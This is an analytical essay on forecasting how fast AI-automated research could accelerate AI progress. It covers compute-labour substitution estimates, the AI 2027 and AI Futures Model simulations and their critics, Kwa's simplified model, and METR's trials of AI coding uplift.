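Suppose research labour grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, progress becomes about 30 times faster, and adding more labour would raise the pace without limit. If σ is 0.5, progress becomes 1.98 times faster, and no amount of extra labour can make it 2 times faster. This second case is Amdahl's law again, with half the work left at its old speed.

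In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated how fast progress could get with fixed compute and unlimited labour. The table restates his results in terms of σ.

| Elasticity σ | Highest possible speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.87 | 100-fold |
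| 0.91 | 1,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson reports that estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2-fold and 100-fold. Epoch AI had used one of these estimates, 0.7 for American manufacturing, to argue that a takeoff driven by software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. But the ceiling rises so steeply as σ approaches 1 that an error of a few hundredths in σ greatly changes the forecast.

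### Estimates from the AI companies

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 yearly observations, from between 2014 and 2024, cover headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and research compute. Chips became far cheaper relative to staff over that decade. Whitfill and Wu used a regression to measure how strongly compute per employee rose with the ratio of wages to chip prices, allowing for fixed differences between companies. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

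In their other specification, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. That number depends on the company's research compute divided by its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

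The answers differ because computation got cheaper, but each frontier experiment needed so much more of it that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying, so experiments' share of spending rose with their relative price, as a complement's does.

Whether an explosion on fixed hardware is possible depends on which specification is right. With σ above 1, it can happen if returns to research pass the threshold of the feedback-loop model. With σ below 1, it requires progress to feed on itself so strongly that a constant human staff could set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

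Neither estimate is strong evidence, however. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so any error in a training figure enters both sides of the regression and could produce part of the change.

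The first estimate falls to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards. A different calculation of compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. But a σ of 0.89 with equal weights would still allow a speed-up of roughly 300-fold, so how far σ is below 1 matters more to a forecaster than whether it is below 1.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The choice between the two specifications depends on whether companies can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson thinks they may be able to, by extrapolating from runs that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against perfect complements.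 It is weaker evidence against milder ones, because Davidson guesses that research labour grew about 100-fold in the same decade, which could have compensated for the fewer experiments.

A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour does not fit past data. Compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, companies should have ended up with far more compute than their staff could use, and should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, which they clearly are not. Davidson accepted this as an argument against the raw-compute version of the bottleneck claim, but thought it was weaker against the near-frontier version, because a company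 has to keep buying compute just to run the same number of ever-larger experiments.

The reader also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, it would be an odd coincidence for the gains from better and faster researchers to stop exactly at the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. A defender of that version would have to say that the slow company had no use for more compute. Davidson doubted this because even slow researchers could have computers search through model designs automatically.

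Evidence about past improvements suggests the opposite. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, together improved it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

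They then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. A better way of dividing computation between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They write that at small scales, algorithmic progress over the decade could have been only 20-fold, which is less than the gain from better hardware.

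The reconstruction comes to 3,360-fold, not 22,000-fold, and it depends on a very long extrapolation from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A better-tuned LSTM would shrink the gap. The study also stops at 2023, before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Its central point is still a problem for any forecast stated in effective compute, because that measure treats an efficiency gain as the same at every scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses this measure, acknowledges that it cannot capture progress that depends on scale.

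If the biggest improvements pay off mainly at large scale, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle both to find and to exploit them. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, so a series of small experiments can sometimes reveal what will happen at scale. Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data that was wrong, partly because their experiments were small, and the error became serious only as models grew. Davidson's reply therefore holds for only some discoveries, and nobody knows what share of future discoveries it will hold for.

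### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, AI 2027, includes some of the largest speed-ups in any published forecast. Its *Takeoff Forecast* gives them as progress multipliers, or how many times faster AI progress runs with AI assistance than with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 25 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 250 for an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. With only human researchers and no extra compute, the median estimates are 19 years for the first step between these milestones and 95 years for the second. The 80% interval for the second step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. With AI assistance, the median dates place both steps within nine months, from July 2027 to April 2028.

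Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that large speedups in AI research require AI to accelerate practically every detail of the work. Developing a model also involves tasks such as collecting and cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. He imagined 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays close to its old speed, so overall progress can be at most about 100 times faster.

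Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. Each describes the weakest skill that could hold up the work, so an AI that still needs people for those ten activities is not yet a Superhuman AI Researcher. One of the scenario's writers agreed with Greenblatt and said their analysis accounts for the bottlenecks. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after a milestone, and said he might now expect the milestones themselves to take longer.

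This reply is correct, but it makes the date of the gate harder to forecast. Greenblatt's sense was that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably need to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. A forecaster who accepts that can expect a short lag after the gate, but has to predict when AI will master the last and hardest part of the work. Benchmarks provide little evidence about that part because their tasks are easily checked.

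The milestone's definition also includes speed. An AI that is no better than a person at some awkward task can still do it 30 times faster. That speed makes up for the lack of greater skill when the work consists of thinking or writing, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week on the available chips.

The remaining bottleneck is compute, and the defence here rests on a guess about how well researchers could use it. One commenter on Newman's post argued that flawless implementation and better research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and reading their results, could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. They supposed that a company's best employee uses compute ten times as well as its median employee, and that AI could exceed the best employee by two such gaps, or 10 × 10 = 100 times. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10-fold implausible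 and one below 30-fold fairly implausible. He reasons that AI researchers could shrink their experiments, stop failing experiments early and optimise every part of the process, options that a washing-machine factory doesn't really have.

These arguments make a speed-up of ten or twenty times believable, but they give little support for one of 2,000 times. With compute fixed, the equal-weights formula allows a 25-fold speed-up only if σ is above about 0.82, and a 2,000-fold one only if σ is above about 0.92. No one has measured σ nearly accurately enough to distinguish between these two values.

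Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He considers the differences within that range small in the early stages, but they matter more for dating a takeoff. With a thousandfold increase in research labour, the pace of progress rises 10-fold at the bottom of his range and 32-fold at the top, so work that takes four months at the top takes over a year at the bottom. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

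### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argued in *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that AI 2027's multipliers would make sense only if the constraints on progress were writing code and using chips efficiently. Much of the progress he has seen comes from researchers exploring data and following hunches. When he and his colleagues built the Tülu 3 models, for example, a small set of artificial instruction data unexpectedly improved mathematics and reasoning too. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone could have reached it by optimising a score. AI systems are getting good at fast trial and error against narrow signals, which refines existing methods but would not have led anyone to train GPT-3.

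Lambert also expects companies to ration compute. He notes that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3. Companies also need chips to serve paying customers, and he thinks they are unlikely to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars of hardware. But this would be the weakest of the limits he describes if automated research began to succeed, because companies would then have strong reason to move chips to it. They could do so much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

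Lambert predicted in 2025 that AI would make a great deal of progress without an "obvious acceleration". The doubling of pace that METR later measured at Anthropic counts against this, and METR found no clear bottleneck there over the next 12 months. By March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepted that AI had become central to building AI, but argued that this loop loses efficiency as it runs, because agents repeat more of each other's work as a company adds more agents and compute to a problem. He therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. A single doubling cannot test this newer claim, which is about whether speed-ups will keep compounding.

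### The last gate sets the date

Suppose that research work is 50% coding, 30% choosing and interpreting experiments, and 20% preparing data, and that AI makes each task 100 times faster once it can do that task. As before, the shares are only an illustration.

| Work that AI can do | Share still at human speed | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 2.0-fold |
| Coding and experiments | 20% | 4.8-fold |
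| Everything | 0% | 100-fold |

A forecaster who chose coding as the gating capability could predict exactly when it would be automated and still see progress only double, because experiments would then become the bottleneck, followed by data. Almost all of the acceleration comes when the last task is automated, whichever task that is.

This changes the odds as well as the size of the speed-up. If each of the three capabilities independently has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, the chance that all three arrive by then is one in eight. If a single advance in general ability would deliver all three together, the chance is one in two. Whether the capabilities will arrive together is one of the main points on which Newman and his critics differ. Greenblatt expects full automation to arrive everywhere at about the same time, apart from vision and physical tasks, and Eli Lifland,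 one of AI 2027's writers, expects more even progress than Newman does. On their view, one gating capability can serve as a proxy for the others.

Davidson questions whether research needs every one of its parts. Companies might reach superintelligence through small experiments, better software around existing models, or data that the models generate themselves, and only one of these routes has to work. If each of the three independently has a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028, the chance that at least one does is seven in eight, and superintelligence would arrive when the first succeeds. His argument is convincing for routes that avoid the scarce input. But if they all need the same chips, a chip shortage would delay them all. The last constraint would then be hardware supply, and forecasters could not use a test of an AI system's abilities to predict when companies will overcome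 it.

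## Simulation models that date takeoff from a research milestone

Forecasters build simulation models to estimate a takeoff date from feedback loops and bottlenecks. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and examine the spread of resulting dates. Some models calculate a date for a gating capability and then the lag from that capability to takeoff. Others represent automation as spreading so gradually that no single capability stands out.

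### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast is an unusually clear lag calculation because it takes the date of the gate as given. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland assumed that a "superhuman coder" would exist in March 2027 and estimated how long superintelligence would take after that. A company has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole of a researcher's job. The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale.

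For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland took the human-only time (how long people would take without AI or extra chips) and shortened it using the progress multiplier, which rises during the step as AI improves.

The multipliers are mostly guesses. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much a company could gain by, for example, putting all its chips on one project at a time (1.5- to 3-fold) or running smaller experiments (1.2- to 2-fold). The product of their guesses was 5.8, and they settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. They thought this was too high, which makes the method weak support for the 5 as well. They replaced 417 with 25, based on two estimates from small surveys, which came to 26 and 24.

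The next multiplier, 250, relies on a survey of friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that better research taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 10. This assumes that better taste keeps speeding up research at the same rate well beyond the human range.

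Consider the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to a superintelligent one, with its median of 19 human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate the multiplier exponentially. If it rises by the same percentage with each unit of progress, then after a fraction x of the work it is 25 · 10^x, and

calendar time = 19 × ∫₀¹ dx / (25 · 10^x) = (19/25) × (0.9 / ln 10) ≈ 0.30 years

Dividing the human-only time by 64 gives about 3.6 months for this step, which agrees with the 0.3 years from the simulation. The first half of the work takes about three quarters of that time, while the multiplier is still fairly low. If the multiplier instead rose by the same percentage each day, the step would take 2.3 months.

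Dividing by 64 shortens the lag but leaves its relative uncertainty unchanged. The 80% range for the human-only time is 2.3 to 380 years, so the range for the calendar time is about two weeks to six years. The forecast gives an upper end of 56 years, but this conflicts with its table of dates, where the late end for the milestone is 2034, so 56 may be a mistake for 5.6.

Most of this range comes from a single judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have accumulated about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches a median researcher at a leading company. Suppose people would then need x more years to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher. The next step takes twice as many doublings of total research, which works out at

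human-only time = (10 + x) × [((10 + x)/10)² − 1]

The result is 19 years if x is 5 and 60 years if x is 10. Their 80% range for x is 1 to 25 years, which gives 2.3 to 394 years, close to the range they report. The formula therefore turns a 25-fold range for one step into a more than 160-fold range for the next.

| Step | Median human-only time | Multiplier | Median calendar time | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
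| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years (with a 15% chance of zero) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | 0 to 1 year |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | 2 weeks to 6 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 4 days to over 100 years |

The three median lags total about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the gate, because the ranges have long tails on the late side. The 80% range for that date runs from June 2027 to after 2100. A forecaster who knew the exact month of the gate would therefore learn little from this model about when superintelligence would arrive.

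The late end of the range is probably too late, because the model holds computing power fixed and companies would keep buying chips. But the range is also too narrow, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. One of the two survey-based estimates of the multiplier for a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the multiplier still rises tenfold during the next step, work that would take humans alone 19 years takes 11 months if the multiplier starts at 8 and less than three weeks if it starts at 139.

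Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch. Three of them gave a median of 11.5 human-only years for this step, well below 19, but a calendar time of one year, more than three times the simulation's. They must have expected a much smaller speed-up from AI.

### titotal's critique of the gate date

A companion model in AI 2027 forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length the forecasters considered sufficient. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

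In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of this model. The first doubling on the superexponential curve takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so all the doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total. The time horizon is then infinite, whatever its starting value and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. A reader who lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the model's most likely date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The forecasters also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it has a large effect on the date.

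titotal found a problem with the model's feedback loop too. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was well over half as fast again as in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. And the few data points then available could not distinguish between very different futures. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 one had an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

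Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for pointing out mistakes. They first said the criticisms would not change their median much, but later amended this to say the criticisms plausibly would. In their fuller *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model bad. They had also argued that a forecast should include a best guess for every factor that matters, and that nobody had produced a better one.

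titotal seems right about the curve. A model that reaches the gate on almost the same date from a horizon of minutes or of nanoseconds is hardly using the measurement. But the forecasters claimed only that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and the critique does not refute that. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, without endorsing any of them, and three reached at least one forecaster's threshold by the middle of 2027.

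The group's next model supports the complaint about feedback. With central estimates, it forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two years of that roughly five-year delay came from a smaller speed-up before that milestone. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had inflated the early gains.

### The AI Futures Model

The group released this replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder, its second with a Superhuman AI Researcher, and its third with superintelligence. All three stages use the same equations, but the main source of acceleration changes.

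In the first stage, AI does a growing share of the coding, and computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. The model's central estimate of the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and computing power is about 0.87, which makes them mild complements. Its 90% interval for how much unlimited coding could speed up research runs from 2-fold to 201-fold, so the strength of the compute bottleneck is as uncertain here as in the theory.

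The second stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. In the model, research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the taste of whoever chooses them. If AI picks experiments that are three times as informative, research goes three times as fast with the same chips. A top human researcher in the model has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and AI's taste improves as effective compute grows.

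In the third stage, better taste produces better software, which produces better taste. The loop accelerates by itself if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's central case, taste improves too slowly for that. With computing power fixed and no further gains from coding, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, as in the core feedback model with an r of about 0.8. The doublings get shorter in 38% of his simulations. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. Over eight months, the same group changed its central case from shortening doublings to lengthening ones, mostly because of a new estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

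Simulations can still reach superintelligence through growth in computing power when the loop does not sustain itself. The median simulation took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one and a half. Lifland shortened the lag partly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This is a reasonable adjustment, but it means the published lag rests on judgement as much as on the simulation.

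In August 2026 the group updated its model to include the time it takes to train a new system before a software improvement has any effect. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this made very fast takeoffs less likely. This training time is the minimum step length that Ord argues the continuous equations omit.

### How time horizon sets the gate

The model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. For the December version, the group made this estimate by extrapolating the past relationship between time horizon and effective compute to a chosen time horizon. The model then calculated when a leading company would reach that level of effective compute, accounting for AI assistance along the way.

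The chosen length is hard to defend. Lifland's central estimate was around 130 years of human work, and Kokotajlo's was much lower. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. How the horizon grows is also disputed. The argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This argument does not establish when that change begins. Kokotajlo found that replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one moved his Automated Coder date from 2029 to 2034.

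Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected most strongly to this part of the model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he pointed out that the setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine that setting. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the research tasks AI actually does at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than such extrapolations imply.

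The same setting changes the lag, even though it concerns only the gate. Kwa found that raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 increased the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers explained that a later gate falls in a period when computing power is growing more slowly, which slows takeoff.

In the simulations, a later gate therefore tends to come with a longer lag. Shared estimates strengthen this correlation, because a run in which AI speeds up research a lot before the gate tends to have a strong effect after it too. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in AI 2027's central case, compared with 17% of all runs. Kokotajlo was not sure the correlation is real, because the computing power built up before a late gate could make takeoff extremely fast.

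### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

By August 2026 the group had two more ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. Lifland and colleagues prefer the one based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work with AI. They also give a simple version that needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means AI gives no help.

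Kokotajlo estimated a starting uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, this takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the uplift for an Automated Coder to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the endpoint thus matters much less here than it does when forecasting from time horizon.

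The present uplift matters more. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The table changes one or both inputs and keeps the endpoint at 20.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Date of Automated Coder |
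|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The doubling time is also based on thin evidence. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of that period raises this to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly. The trend may still be informative if staff overestimate their uplift by a constant factor, but not if their enthusiasm is growing.

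The remaining method uses revenue. In December 2025 the group noted that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to automated coding.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be, because each method supplies only the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires and the rest of the model is the same. The forecasters also chose each method's inputs knowing roughly what dates they expected. Their final August medians, which allow for factors outside the model, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

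### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa built a model to see how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity was necessary. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as one METR researcher's simplified version of the larger model, so it is not an official METR forecast.

Let A be software efficiency, as in the core feedback model, C computing power, L the human research staff and p the share of research tasks that AI can do. The equations are

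growth rate of A = (L / (1 − p))^α · C^ζ · A^(−b)

p / (1 − p) = (C · A / E)^v

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so as p rises the same staff concentrates on fewer tasks. At 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as many. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further effective compute automates the rest. The exponents α and ζ describe how much research benefits from more labour and from more computing power.

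The date can be roughly estimated from the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, at which AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85. To reach 99%, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to rise 165-fold, which takes 165^2.85, or about two million, times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI reaches 99% in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The full simulation, in which the growth of computing power slows after 2029, has a median in 2032.

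The date depends most on v and on b, which measures how fast improvements get harder to find. According to METR, the date moves into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and a b of 0.9 gives 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His claim about "any reasonable model" is too strong to rest on a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up, with parameters he calls educated guesses. He also couldn't test the model against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

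In this model, the share of work that AI automates rises smoothly towards 100% without reaching it, so nothing special happens at 99%. With α at the middle of its range, about 0.21, concentrating labour a hundredfold speeds up research only about 2.6-fold if computing power stays the same. Software feedback also stays too weak to sustain itself across all of Kwa's ranges. Even with α and v at their highest values, a 1% gain in software efficiency raises research effort by less than 0.24%, which is below the threshold set by b, at least 0.3.

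Research output nonetheless grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations, because automation and computing power grow together. Many people would call that a takeoff, but much of the growth happens before AI reaches the 99% milestone, so a forecaster could not date the takeoff by adding a lag to that milestone. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative about automation, and it leaves out superhuman research taste. He therefore presents the model as a forecast of when automation arrives and warns that takeoff could be faster than it implies.

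### Models with no single gate

Tom Davidson's full takeoff model, from 2023, was already based on gradual automation. Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and, starting from comparisons with the human brain, estimated the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do all of them. He then estimated how much less it would take to automate 20% of the tasks. Between those two points, each newly automated task speeds up research a little, so the next one is automated sooner.

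When automation increases gradually, the forecaster has to predict how long the increase will take. Suppose, for illustration, that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's model at the start of 2026, going from 20% to full automation takes about 3.6 years, and less if automation speeds up growth on the way. If the gap is only 100-fold, it takes 1.8 years. An observer could see automation spreading during those years and revise the forecast, which is harder when the forecast depends on a capability that AI either has or lacks.

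Epoch AI's GATE builds on Davidson's model, but the feedback from AI progress to further research runs through the economy. Better software directly supplies more AI labour for research in Davidson's model, whereas in GATE investors decide how much of the world's output to spend on software research. AI 2027 notes that this makes takeoff less abrupt, although full automation comes somewhat earlier. The same change to a model can therefore bring the milestone forward and lengthen the takeoff that follows.

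The two models also assume very different limits on software efficiency. GATE's default limit is 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson's is a trillion-fold increase. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low. In most of Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035, and the upper part of that range exceeds GATE's limit.

Neither Davidson nor Epoch claims that their model is good at predicting what happens close to or after full automation. Davidson treated that period separately and gave a 65% chance that software alone would then keep accelerating, with a median gain of 100- to 1,000-fold in effective compute if it did. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a much larger gain, mainly because they disagree with him about how to measure past progress. Davidson mostly measured how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match old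 results. They would instead measure how much more computing power old algorithms would need to match new results, and they suspect that for some abilities no amount would be enough. Davidson doubled his estimate of r to allow for this, but they think that is too little. A larger r would mean a shorter lag, but no one has been able to measure it directly because old algorithms have never been run with enough computing power.

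## Experiments and benchmarks: whether passing a test of research skill makes research faster

Two of the most important inputs to the simulation models, coding uplift and research taste, come largely from surveys and guesses. Researchers can partly measure both by giving people or AI systems real tasks and timing or grading the work. If these measurements tracked the pace of research, a forecaster could test for the gating capability directly.

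### Trials of coding with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

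The developers expected AI to cut their completion times by 24%, but it increased them by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design of the trial, had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had cut their completion times by 20%.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not inflate their output by making code longer or splitting one job into several. The setting was unusual, though, because the projects were large and mature, with strict quality standards. The developers knew them very well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the slowdown would hold elsewhere or for later models. Their more lasting finding is that skilled people misjudged even the direction of the effect,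 which is a good reason to distrust staff surveys of uplift. METR (2026) similarly warns that respondents to its own survey struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in a February update that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the newcomers. Forecasters have compared these results, which equal 1.2-fold and 1.04-fold speed-ups, with Anthropic's staff reports. Both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown.

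METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, which it thinks was probably larger than measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Others refused to take part, and METR probably put off more by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

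An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20% by assuming deliberately high gains on the missing work. Because those gains are assumed, the true speed-up could be higher than 20%. Some work was also missing from the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

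As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it. Trials that compare work with and without AI will therefore become less reliable just as AI approaches the gating capability, unless METR finds a design that keeps AI enthusiasts in the comparison group. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks.

### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Tests of AI systems working alone don't need a human comparison group. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says, in posts collected by PulseAugur, that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

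The score rose 17-fold in 11 months, doubling about every 2.7 months. But it measures how fast the finished code runs, so it depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. A company's main training code has already been tuned for years, so a 52-fold speedup there is unlikely. The human comparison also stops at eight hours, so it doesn't show how long a person would need to reach 52-fold.

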